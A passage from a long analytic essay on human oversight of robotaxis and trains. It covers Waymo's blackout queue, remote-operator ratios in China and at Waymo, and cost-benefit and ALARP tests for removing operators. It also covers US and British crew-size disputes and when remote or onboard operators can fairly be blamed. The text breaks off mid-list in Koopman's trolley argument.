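Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Several accounts misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and Waymo's crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

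A shortage of assistants does not seem to fully explain why the queue lasted all evening. If all 7,000 crossings and all 1,593 stops had each needed a 30-second answer, that would have been 72 hours of work, which 70 assistants could do in about an hour. The assistants also serve other cities, and some answers surely took longer than 30 seconds, but those factors alone should not have stretched the work over the whole evening.

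The way Waymo managed the queue probably made it worse. Its software matches each request only with an assistant certified for that type, so the number who could answer may have been well below 70. Before Waymo explained the stoppage, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor sorting and assigning of requests could make delays spiral. Smith also noticed that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. The order of the answers then matters, because a car at the back of a jam cannot move until the one at the front does. Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the stoppage an "operational management failure".

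Waymo has not explained why the surge came at about 5 p.m., hours after the first signals lost power. One possible reason is that the sun had just set and a signal without power is harder to recognize at night, but this is only a guess.

The hotline for police and firefighters also had a queue. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, so the blackout increased their workload as well as that of the hotline staff. Suspending the service stopped new rides but did not help cars that were already stuck, which may be why the reports peaked afterward.

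Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This is better than adding staff because it reduces requests when they would otherwise all arrive at once. The drawback is that cars now cross some dark intersections without the human check that Waymo once thought prudent.

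At a hearing in March 2026, city supervisors asked whether using assistants in the Philippines had contributed to the long waits. Waymo's Chinmay Jain answered that their location "had no implications", which is plausible, since network delay adds only a quarter of a second to a wait of several minutes. The company said it could bring in more assistants when demand rises, but would not say how many it had added for emergencies. Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), but readers can estimate it from figures the company had published two weeks earlier.

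From July 1, 2026, a California law required companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. The law covers those calls but not the cars' own requests for help. Cummings, now at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the blackout showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

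### China's rule of one to three

China's Ministry of Transport set a minimum ratio of remote safety officers to fully autonomous taxis in its *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). These taxis may run without a safety officer aboard if the city government approves, but the company must have at least one remote officer for every three vehicles. Taxis with lower levels of automation need an officer in the car, as do all autonomous buses.

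The 1 to 3 ratio and Waymo's 1 to 43 describe different jobs. The guidelines require safety officers to be able to take control of the vehicle and handle emergencies, while Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars and cannot drive them. An officer with three cars can give each one 20 minutes of attention an hour, compared with 84 seconds for a Waymo assistant with 43. The ratios are a poor way to compare the companies' software, because a cautious regulator would set a low ratio for even an excellent car.

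An officer who looks at three screens in turn would miss nearly half of the hazards that leave 1.2 seconds to spare, so the one-to-three rule does not replace a safety driver. If the officers mainly help cars that have already stopped, one officer for every three cars is far more staff than the work requires. The rule suits hazards that develop over about ten seconds, and it limits how many cars one person may have to drive out of trouble at the same time.

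The rule may already be out of date. Translators at Georgetown University had found no final version of the guidelines by October 2025, and Human Progress reports that the ratio requirement has since loosened.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

A second robotaxi failure, in China, raises the question of whether more remote staff would have helped. On March 31, 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go cars began stopping on the streets of Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the start at 8:57 p.m. and the local fleet at more than 1,000 cars. Police told AP that over 100 cars had stopped because of a "system malfunction". Some stopped on expressways, and there were minor collisions but no injuries.

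Passengers could not get help quickly. One saw a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. When the passenger pressed the emergency button, an employee said help was on its way. The passenger eventually opened the door and got out. Another passenger needed 30 minutes to reach a representative, according to a journalist quoted in ForkLog's *Apollo Go robotaxi malfunction leads to road accidents* (2026). City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reported that when a reporter called, customer service said it knew of no widespread fault and could only investigate if given a vehicle number. The people answering the phones apparently could not see the status of the whole fleet.

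If Baidu had kept to one officer for every three cars, it would have had over 330 officers for 1,000 cars, enough to assign one to each of the 100 or so cars that stopped. Either Baidu had far fewer officers than that, or they could not reach the cars.

The cause is still uncertain. Customer service staff blamed network problems, according to EVMagz. If the fault cut the link or disabled a central computer that every car depended on, it both stopped the cars and locked out the remote staff, and no ratio of staff to cars would have helped. But in San Francisco the link evidently worked, since most cars got moving again without a crew, so better sorting and more assistants would have helped.

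When remote staff cannot connect to the cars, street crews have to go to them, which is slower, and cars may have to wait for a free crew. If 20 crews each took 20 minutes to reach and move a car, they would need 100 minutes to clear 100 cars. It would help more if the cars could pull over without the central system, so that stranded passengers could at least wait at the curb.

The official response is hard to establish. Miller (2026), in *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension*, reports that China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles on April 29 and blames the stoppage on a cloud system failure. The source is an investor website, which is weak evidence for either claim.

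### Deciding which car comes first

Sorting a queue changes who waits but does not shorten it. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 cars in the 21-minute queue are blocking an ambulance, a tram or an intersection. If assistants took requests in order of arrival, those cars would wait about 10 minutes on average. If the 30 went first, 70 assistants could reach all of them immediately, and the other cars would wait about 13 seconds longer.

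Waymo told San Francisco in March that it was building a system to rank problems. The system needs information that the cars don't have, because a car waiting at a dark signal cannot detect that an ambulance is stuck three vehicles behind it. The city's fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" messages directly into its software, which would provide some of that information. At the hearing, Waymo's representative would not commit to doing so.

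More ambitious software would find the cars that need help but have not asked. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built at Purdue University and Toyota. Each car sends a short message with the nearby lanes, the objects it has detected, their predicted movements and its own planned path. A language model on a central computer summarizes the situation and scores its urgency from 0 to 10. A 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, a 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and a 10 means there is immediate danger. An operator can read the summary before deciding what to do, which should shorten the time that Cummings and Mitchell counted for getting oriented.

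The message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the camera pictures, so it takes 80 to 200 milliseconds over a public 5G network instead of 800 to 1,000.

Peng and colleagues tested the scores on 1,982 examples from recorded drives. They made many of the bad plans by replacing the human driver's path with a different maneuver, such as accelerating instead of holding a steady speed. Another AI model drafted the correct scores, and people checked them. *FleetAgent* scored too low, or more than two points too high, in 12.1% of cases. The best general-purpose model, GPT-4o working from a written description, did so in 13.6%, a difference that may be due to chance. The failure rate also combines scores that are too high, which waste an operator's time, with scores that are too low, which hide a danger.

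*FleetAgent* takes about 4.4 seconds to produce an answer, so in Tempe its warning would have come about a second before impact, too late for a remote operator to prevent the crash. Its score would probably have been low anyway because, like an alert vest, it relies on what the car has detected and predicted. Ranking software of this kind can catch a bad plan if the car has perceived the road correctly, but not one that looks sensible because of a perception error.

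False alarms would also take up staff time that the software is meant to save. If the software scored 3,000 cars once a minute and wrongly rated 1% of them as urgent, operators would get 30 needless alerts a minute. At 30 seconds each, these alerts would occupy 15 of Waymo's 70 assistants.

Peng and colleagues had no access to a working remote operations center, so no operators took part in the test. They plan to study whether the scores help people make better decisions. That study should include dangerous cars that the software scores as safe, because an operator who trusts the ranking has little reason to check the cars at the bottom.

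## Weighing safety, cost and convenience

An operator who oversees more cars costs less per mile, so companies and regulators seldom decide where operators sit or how many cars each one oversees on safety grounds alone. They have four main ways of comparing placements.

| Method | What it counts | When the operator can go | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Every gain and harm, in money | When the savings exceed the harm | Anyone, since only the total matters |
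| As low as reasonably practicable | The risk an operator removes and the cost of keeping one | When the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk | The people exposed, but only to risks that would cost far too much to remove |
| At least as safe as today | Risk alone | When the new arrangement is no more dangerous | The same total as now, though it may shift between groups |
| Staged removal | Incidents at each stage | When the previous stage went well | People near the first trials |

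Cost-benefit analysis requires a dollar value for preventing a death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Economists derive such figures from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

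The "as low as reasonably practicable" test, or ALARP, comes from British safety law. In 1949, after a fall of coal killed a miner, an English court ruled that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The law sets no ratio, but safety analysts tend to use factors between 2 and 10.

The "at least as safe" test does not consider cost. French railway engineers use a version whose name translates as "overall at least as good", which allows a railway to add risk in one place if it removes as much in another. Removing the operator in stages, as Beijing did with its robotaxis, replaces a single decision with several smaller ones.

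### One operator for three cars

If an operator aboard a robotaxi costs the company $25 an hour and the car averages 15 mph, the operator costs $1.67 a mile. If the same person supervises three cars from a desk, the cost falls to 56 cents a mile, a saving of $1.11.

break-even distance = value of a statistical life / saving per mile = $14.2 million / $1.11 = 12.8 million miles

By this calculation, the move is worthwhile if it causes less than one extra death per 12.8 million miles, or 7.8 per 100 million. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives a US road death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles for 2025, and its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. The company could therefore add seven times the 2025 national rate to its cars' existing death rate and still show a net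 gain.

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would save about $231 million a year. The analysis would favor the move even if it caused 16 more deaths a year. At the national average rate, about two people would die over the distance the fleet drives in a year.

Few people would accept that result, and the calculation leaves out injuries and damage. If those cost as much as the deaths, the break-even point moves to one death per 26 million miles, which is still 3.5 times the national rate. A better objection is that the company and its riders share the $1.11, while pedestrians and other drivers bear much of the risk and get nothing for it. The $14.2 million is based on what people will accept for risks to themselves, so it is a poor guide to the risks a company may impose on strangers.

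The calculation also compares only two arrangements, though the company could choose many others. Each further step saves less than the one before, so a smaller increase in danger cancels out the saving.

| Cars per operator | Operator cost per mile | Saved by this step | Extra deaths per 100 million miles that cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.67 | | |
| 3 | $0.56 | $1.11 | 7.8 |
| 10 | $0.17 | $0.39 | 2.7 |
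| 43 | $0.04 | $0.13 | 0.9 |

A company that has already moved from one car per operator to ten has gained most of the available savings. Going from ten to 43 would save another 13 cents a mile, but an increase in the death rate somewhat smaller than the current national rate would cancel that gain.

Because companies pay operators by the hour, an operator's cost per mile falls as speed rises. At 60 mph, an operator aboard the car costs only 42 cents a mile, and sharing one operator among three cars saves 28 cents of that. The lower cost is another reason to put a safety driver back at the wheel on faster roads, as Tesla and Beijing did.

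The best argument for removing operators is that lower fares would persuade more people to stop driving themselves. As a hypothetical example, suppose people travel 200 million miles. Supervised robotaxis cause 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles but are so expensive that people use them for only half the distance and drive the rest at the national rate, taken here as 1.1. The total is 1.5 deaths. Unsupervised robotaxis cause 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles but are cheap enough to replace all the driving, so the total is 1.2. Removing the supervisor saves lives in this example even though each robotaxi becomes more dangerous. The argument fails if the new riders would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and it requires robotaxis that are already much safer than human drivers.

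Waymo's staffing gives a rough idea of what remote help costs. If its 70 or so assistants on duty were paid $25 an hour around the clock, their wages would come to about 7 cents for each mile the fleet drives. Those in the Philippines probably earn less, but the figure leaves out roadside crews, desks and data links. At the same wage, the two employees in each of Uber's early test cars would have cost $3.33 a mile at 15 mph. Most of the saving therefore comes from no longer watching every car, since a remote supervisor assigned to a single car saves no wages.

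### The same example under the other tests

Under ALARP the company would have to keep its onboard operators unless their cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk they reduce. With a factor of 10, it must keep them if they prevent at least one death per 128 million miles, compared with one per 12.8 million in the plain calculation. If the car alone were as dangerous as the average American driver, the company could still remove an operator who caught less than about 70% of its fatal mistakes. British regulators are also reluctant to accept savings as a reason for removing a safeguard that is already in place, so removing an operator is harder to justify than never hiring one.

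The "at least as safe" test runs into a shortage of evidence. By a common statistical rule, a fleet that has gone a certain distance without a death can rule out, with 95% confidence, any death rate higher than

3 / distance driven

A company needs to drive about 273 million miles without a death to rule out a death rate above 1.10 per 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in 68 weeks. Tesla would take about 65 years at its pace of 3.1 million driverless miles in nine months, though its fleet is growing. Companies therefore measure safety by injuries, which are more common.

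The baseline for a safety comparison also matters. A robotaxi can be safer than the average human driver and still be more dangerous than the same robotaxi with an attentive supervisor. A regulator who requires only that it be safer than the average driver may approve removing a supervisor who was preventing deaths.

Staged removal limits the harm if the company turns out to be wrong. Even at the break-even rate of one extra death per 12.8 million miles, ten cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cause an extra death only about once in 25 years. A year without a death in such a trial therefore shows almost nothing about safety, so whoever decides on the next stage needs to see how often the operators stepped in.

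### Two-person crews on American freight trains

Technology has taken over work that crews once did on American freight trains, although the trains are not autonomous. Crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The engineer drives, and the conductor manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. A newer system, positive train control, is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from speeding and a few other errors. Some railroads want to run trains with only an engineer.

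In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the crew size had contributed. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) nevertheless proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, while admitting that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on which crew size was safer. In 2019 it issued an order that withdrew the proposal for lack of evidence and tried to stop states from making their own rules. A court threw out that order in 2021, and in April 2024 the agency issued its *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024).

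The FRA interpreted the lack of data in favor of railroads that wanted smaller crews in 2019 but against them in 2024, though the data had hardly improved. The outcome of such disputes often depends on which side has the burden of proof.

The rule requires at least two crew members on most trains, and both must travel with the train, so a conductor who meets it along the way to help does not count. Small railroads may keep one-person operations that were at least two years old if they notify the agency, adopt certain operating rules and fit an alerter, a device that stops the train when the engineer does nothing for a set time. A large railroad that wants to run a train with one person must submit a risk assessment showing that this would be "as safe or safer" than using two, and then report on the operation every year. The rule combines the "at least as safe" test with staged removal.

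The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. Alerters account for two-thirds of that, and the rest is mostly paperwork. The agency did not have enough data to put a dollar value on the benefits, but it hardly needed one, because preventing a single death in that decade would be worth more than the rule costs.

The railroads objected that the FRA had left out the rule's largest cost, the wages they could save by dropping the conductor. The FRA answered that railroads already running two-person crews would incur no costs. That is true if none of them would have dropped the conductor anyway, but then the rule also prevents no accidents on their trains. If some would have, the analysis should include both the lost savings and the avoided accidents.

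Suppose, for a rough estimate, that a conductor costs $50 an hour and a freight train averages 25 mph, so the conductor costs $2 a mile. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, a conductor has to prevent one death every 7.1 million miles to justify that cost. At the 2022 rate, railroads have about ten accidents caused by human error over that distance, few of which kill anyone. A conductor therefore looks like poor value if only ordinary accidents are counted. But preventing one disaster on the scale of Lac-Mégantic would justify the pay of conductors over more than 330 million miles. Whether conductors are worth their cost depends almost entirely on how often they prevent a catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

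The FRA's strongest-looking statistic is the rate of accidents caused by human error, which rose 41% between 2013 and 2022, from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train miles. Large railroads ran their main-line trains with at least two people aboard during that period, so much of the increase must have happened with a conductor present. The increase may be a good reason for caution about changing anything, but it is not evidence that conductors prevent such accidents.

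The railroads based their case on these gaps. The Association of American Railroads' *AAR Statement on FRA’s Final Crew-Size Rule* (2024) called the rule "unfounded" and said it had no proven connection to safety. The industry also told the court that the "as safe or safer" standard was "virtually impossible" to meet.

Unions and other supporters pointed out that a second crew member, the conductor, can set hand brakes, help a colleague who falls ill, or uncouple cars to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing. One former engineer described a conductor who ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn a small child off the track after the horn and bell had failed. More than 98.5% of about 13,500 public comments backed the rule, but that share reflects how well its supporters organized more than how many accidents the rule would prevent. The accounts do identify jobs that positive train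 control cannot do. A remote conductor could talk to the engineer but could not do most of these jobs, such as setting hand brakes, because they need someone at the train.

In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The majority held that an agency may act without "gold-standard quantitative data", since major rail accidents are rare and waiting for enough of them would defeat the purpose of prevention. It dismissed the lost savings as speculation because a railroad could still apply to use a one-person crew. The court also found that an earlier Supreme Court decision on counting costs did not apply, because the railroad safety law does not require the agency to find its rules "appropriate", according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. The dissenting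 judge replied that the FRA had not identified a single accident it could attribute to having one crew member instead of two.

Both opinions are right about the evidence. The majority's reasoning better suits a danger that may kill dozens of people at once, but it would be easier to accept if the agency were collecting data that could eventually settle the matter. In 2016 the NTSB recommended that accident reports record how many people were in the controlling cab. If any railroad gets approval to run one-person trains, its annual reports on them could also help.

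The rule took effect in June 2024. The Trump administration defended it in court, and the engineers' union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, gave the administration "full credit" for doing so. By late September 2026, railroad groups had asked the full court to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*).

### Driver-only trains in Britain

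Britain's long dispute over train crews concerns a much smaller task, checking that nobody is caught in the doors before a train leaves. On many trains a guard does this, usually from one of the passenger doors. Under driver-only operation, the driver does it from the cab, using monitors fed by cameras along the outside of the train.

*GTR* (2017), a report on the operator Southern by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, compared the driver's view of the doors with the guard's. Southern wanted to keep the monitors on until the train reached about 4 mph, so the driver could see the doors as the train began to move. A guard can do that only when dispatching from a driving cab. The benefit is brief, because a train that accelerates at 0.5 meters per second squared reaches 4 mph in about 3.6 seconds, after 3 meters. During those seconds the driver also has to watch the track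 ahead, and Southern had to assess the risk of a driver passing a red signal while looking at the screens.

The cameras worked well enough in the inspector's day and night tests, but picture quality varied, and the report recommended better lens cleaning. Some stations did not yet meet the minimum lighting standard, and Southern promised not to use the method there until they did. The regulator concluded that trains could run safely this way "with suitable equipment, procedures and competent staff". A union leader quoted in CIHT's *Rail unions reject train operation review* objected that the report "doesn't say it is safe, merely that it can be safe". That is accurate, and the conditions matter because a dirty lens can hide a trapped hand at every platform on the route.

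The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), the industry's safety body, compared the two methods using statistics on past accidents and found that relying on drivers added no danger. Its managing director told RAIL (2016) that the finding was based on 30 years of data. The RMT union replied that driver-only trains had caught more passengers in their doors and had dragged some of them.

The University of Huddersfield's *Driver-only trains safe as trains with driver and guard* gives the figures behind the RSSB's position, summarizing an article by George Bearfield, the RSSB's director of system safety. Serious and fatal incidents among people getting on and off were most common on trains with guards at unstaffed platforms, where driver-only trains did slightly better. At staffed platforms, driver-only trains did much better. Bearfield separately told RAIL that the risks were so low that it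 was "impossible to distinguish any meaningful difference" between the methods. That statement is safer to rely on than the comparison, because only four passengers died in accidents at the platform edge in 2016–17, and a few deaths a year are too few to distinguish methods with similar risks. Separating staffed from unstaffed platforms removes one source of bias, but driver-only trains may also have run on busier lines with newer trains and better lighting.

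Bearfield puts a regular commuter's chance of dying in a dispatch accident at about 1 in 6.7 million a year. This is well below the risk of about one in a million that Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats as broadly acceptable. Bearfield's figure for a commuter's total risk on the railway is 1 in 400,000, which is above that threshold, although the article appears to put both risks below it.

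Under the ALARP test, door safety alone does little to justify the cost of a guard. Rail Technology Magazine gives the dispatch risk as one "fatality and weighted injury" per 850 million journeys, a measure that counts injuries as fractions of a death. Suppose a guard costs £25 an hour and 400 people an hour board the train. Covering 850 million journeys would then take 2.1 million hours and cost £53 million. British analysts value a prevented death at roughly £2 million, so even a guard who prevented every dispatch accident would cost about 25 times the benefit, well above the usual limit of 10 times.

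The case for a guard therefore has to rest on other work, such as evacuating a train, helping disabled passengers and dealing with violence. Bearfield rightly calls disabled access and security distinct from the safety of driver dispatch, but a railway that removes the guard loses these other services too, and a study of door safety cannot measure their value. Eddie Dempsey of the RMT argues in The Independent that trains need a guaranteed second person who can respond to a range of events.

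The savings are harder to estimate. In 2011 Sir Roy McNulty's review of rail costs recommended driver-only operation as the "default position", as part of a plan to cut costs by 30%, according to Railnews' *McNulty* (2011). The Office of Rail and Road (2011) estimated that all of McNulty's proposals together would save £700 million to £1 billion a year by 2019, but that figure does not show how much would come from guards. Southern still planned to have an on-board supervisor as well as a driver, so giving drivers control of the doors probably saved little in wages at first, but it gave the company flexibility. According to the Office of Rail and Road, a train whose driver controls the doors can run without a second person if the rostered one is unavailable, provided that the route has passed an assessment for driver-only trains. A train that needs a guard would have to be canceled.

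This explains why both sides fought so hard over a button. A train without a second crew member is better than no train for passengers in a hurry, but it may be useless to a wheelchair user who needs someone to put down a ramp at an unstaffed station.

### Convenience

In disputes over where to place operators, people tend to present convenience as a matter of safety or cost, but it is easier to weigh separately. Convenience includes the operators' comfort, the space they take up and the nuisance that a cautious system causes.

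A desk is a more comfortable place to work than a car. The operator can stand up, use a toilet and go home after each shift, and can't be injured if the vehicle crashes. A control room also makes short stints practical, because a remote supervisor can hand over to the next person in the room. Companies with sites in different time zones can avoid night shifts, since 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. in San Francisco in winter is 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. in Manila.

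These comforts can improve safety, since rested people notice more, but that depends on how the company uses them. Vigilance should improve if the control room lets supervisors work half-hour stints, but if the company uses it to give each person more screens, operators miss more despite being comfortable. Airlines face a similar choice with solo cruise, which would let one pilot sleep longer.

There is little evidence for the argument that remote operators will also be less careful because they are not at risk in a crash. The Tempe operator looked at her phone even though she was in the car.

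An onboard operator also takes up a seat. This matters little in a five-seat Model Y, since few taxi rides need every seat, but in the two-seat Cybercab it leaves room for only one passenger. A company running such small robotaxis will therefore want to end onboard supervision as soon as possible, regardless of the safety record.

False stops are the inconvenience that affects safety most. If a needless stop delays a rider and four drivers behind by 20 seconds each, and their time is worth $20 an hour, the stop costs about 56 cents. At $14.2 million a life, about 25 million such stops would cost as much as one death, so stopping is nearly always the better choice for a supervisor who is in doubt on a city street. This holds only if the stops themselves are harmless, because one fatal rear-end collision in every 25 million stops would cost as much as all the lost time.

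In practice people tolerate far fewer false stops than that. Riders complain, companies worry about how the service looks, and engineers adjust the system to stop less often, as Uber's did before the Tempe crash. A cost-benefit analysis that counts only the time lost to false stops misses the greater harm, which is that people weaken or switch off a safeguard that annoys them. Reducing false alarms can therefore be worth a lot of money even when each one costs little.

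## When an operator can fairly be held responsible

Cost and convenience often decide where an operator sits, but when the machine hurts someone, police and reporters tend to look at the operator first. Whether that is fair depends on what the operator could have done. A person is answerable for failing to prevent harm only if that person

1. could have noticed the danger,
2. had a control that would have prevented the harm, and
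3. had enough time to use it.

These three conditions are the parts of the time budget, applied to a person instead of a design. "Could" means could with the care the job reasonably demands, which is less than perfect attention. The principle sets only a minimum, so an operator who meets all three conditions may still have a good excuse. It also doesn't settle who pays the victim, because an insurer can pay even when no one is at fault.

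The Law Commission's *Remote driving* (2023), advice to the British government from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, proposes a similar test for people who drive cars from a distance. A remote driver working for a licensed company would have a defense if a competent and careful driver "placed in the same circumstances" would have done no better. The company would be responsible for anything beyond the driver's knowledge or control, such as a lost connection, a broken sensor or a badly designed workstation.

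### A monitor, an assistant and a driver

A monitor in the passenger seat may have only a stop button. If a pedestrian steps out four seconds ahead on a 25 mph street, all three conditions hold, and a monitor who was reading a text message is to blame for not pressing the button. If a truck reverses toward the car, the monitor may see it coming for five seconds but have no way to back the car up. The second condition fails, and whoever gave the monitor that seat and only that button is responsible instead.

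Level crossings call for a stricter reading of the second condition: a control should count only if the person can tell, in the moment, how to use it. At a crossing, pressing the button can save the car or strand it in the train's path, depending on a few meters' difference in the car's position. A monitor who stops the car on the tracks has a working control and uses it promptly, but cannot reasonably work out when pressing it would help.

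A monitor who took the job knowing about the button is obliged at most to do what the button allows, and perhaps to report problems. A monitor who had watched the car misjudge crossings for weeks and told nobody would share the blame for the next mistake.

For a remote assistant, any deadline comes from the employer, because the car has usually stopped before it sends a question. An assistant who needs 20 seconds to check a scene properly can answer 180 requests an hour. If 240 come in, the assistant must either cut each check to 15 seconds or end the hour with 60 cars still waiting. A wrong answer given in a hurry is then mostly the fault of whoever set the staffing, particularly if the company penalizes slow answers. The other conditions can fail too, if the picture does not show the signal or the screen offers only "yes" and "no". But an assistant who guesses in a quiet hour, with a clear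 picture and a "can't tell" button, can fairly be held responsible.

British officials have not yet decided how much work one assistant should be given. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, asked what should limit the number of vehicles that one assistant supports.

Philosophers usually hold that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A safety driver looking at a phone cannot notice a pedestrian, so the first condition, applied only to the emergency, would seem to excuse the driver. It would also excuse a drunk driver who was too slow to brake. But when the safety driver picked up the phone, it was easy to foresee that looking away might kill someone, and easy to leave the phone in a bag. The three conditions therefore apply to that moment as well as to the emergency.

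A driver who faces the road but stops taking it in after 40 minutes cannot be held responsible by tracing the lapse to an earlier choice, because the driver never chose to lapse and the employer set the length of the shift. Footage from an inward-facing camera can help distinguish this driver from one who chose to look away, so it can be used to clear an operator as well as convict one.

### The moral crumple zone

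People often ignore such distinctions when they publicly assign blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it.

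Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The accident began with a clogged pipe that had caused problems for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

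The second example is Air France 447. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned further down, if at all, that Airbus had known about icing in the speed probes and had begun replacing them. This aircraft still had the old probes. Elish also points to how US regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a botched handover can only count as the pilot's failure. Certifying the pilot and autopilot together would reveal handovers that few pilots can manage.

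Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because a software error falsely indicated to the technician that no dose had been delivered. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine. Elish explains that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and that the public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation. Moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicized accident, when few facts are available and the operator's mistake is the easiest to describe.

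Elish describes how people perceive blame and leaves legal liability aside. The concept alone cannot show that blame in a particular case is misplaced, so the three conditions are still needed. At Three Mile Island the operators had working controls and plenty of time, but their instruments were misleading, so the first condition was not met. Air France 447 is a harder case because the pilots had a stall warning and a stick that could have lowered the nose, but also had good reason to distrust the information in the cockpit. Some blame for the pilots seems fair there, though much less than they received in the headlines.

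### The prosecution of the Uber operator

Soon after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the operator, as Elish recounts. Uber quickly settled with the victim's family, and in 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging the company criminally. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a reduced charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, BusinessLIVE (2023) reported. According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, the offense was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

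She did not have to respond instantly, so the journal's question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to do so does not apply to her case. By the NTSB's estimate, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, along with a wheel, a brake and a clear view. All three conditions held for someone watching the road, so the case against her rests on her choice to look away.

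The case for holding the Uber operator responsible is serious. Uber had forbidden phones, and watching the road was her job. The pedestrian had no say in the test and depended on the operator to do that job properly. The case would be different if the operator had been looking at the touchscreen Uber gave her for logging events. Elish, writing before the investigation finished, treated that as possible, but the NTSB's evidence pointed to her phone. It is hard to call her merely a moral crumple zone when she could have prevented the death by doing what she had agreed to do.

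Another, weaker argument for prosecution is that it makes other operators more careful. Uber's operators already risked dismissal, and some still used their phones. A criminal charge brought two and a half years after a crash probably deters operators less than a chime that sounds after three seconds.

The principle also applies to Uber, which meets its conditions more easily than the operator does. Uber could have noticed the danger, because its cameras had recorded operators on their phones. It had controls that would probably have prevented the death, including the Volvo's emergency braking and the second employee it had removed from the car, and it had months to use them.

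Uber's greater blame does not reduce the operator's, because two people who each could have stopped a death can both be fully responsible for it. The Uber case was unfair mainly because only one of the responsible parties faced a criminal charge.

The reduced charge of endangerment fits what she did better than the original charge of negligent homicide. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, and negligent homicide means causing a death through criminal negligence. She clearly created a risk by looking away, but whether that caused the death depended a great deal on what Uber's engineers had switched off.

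### Do remote assistants owe a duty of care?

The operator in Tempe was clearly supervising, but robotaxi companies argue that their remote assistants only give advice. All seven companies questioned by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. On this view, the software is the driver, so any crash that follows bad advice results from a software fault.

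In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman replies that a car requests help only when it cannot decide alone. If the person's answer changes what the car does, that person has helped to make the decision and has a duty to make it carefully. If the answer changes nothing, the request was pointless. Koopman develops this argument with an imaginary trolley whose only driving task is to obey traffic lights.

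1. A driver aboard mistakes a red light for green, presses the accelerator and hits someone.
2. The driver moves to a distant desk with a video feed and the same pedals.
3. Buttons marked "stop" and "go" replace the pedals.
4. Software obeys the lights, and the person steps in when it makes a mistake.
5. When the software is unsure of a light, it also stops and asks what color it is.
6. The person connects only to answer these questions, and each answer passes through machine-learning software before the trolley moves.
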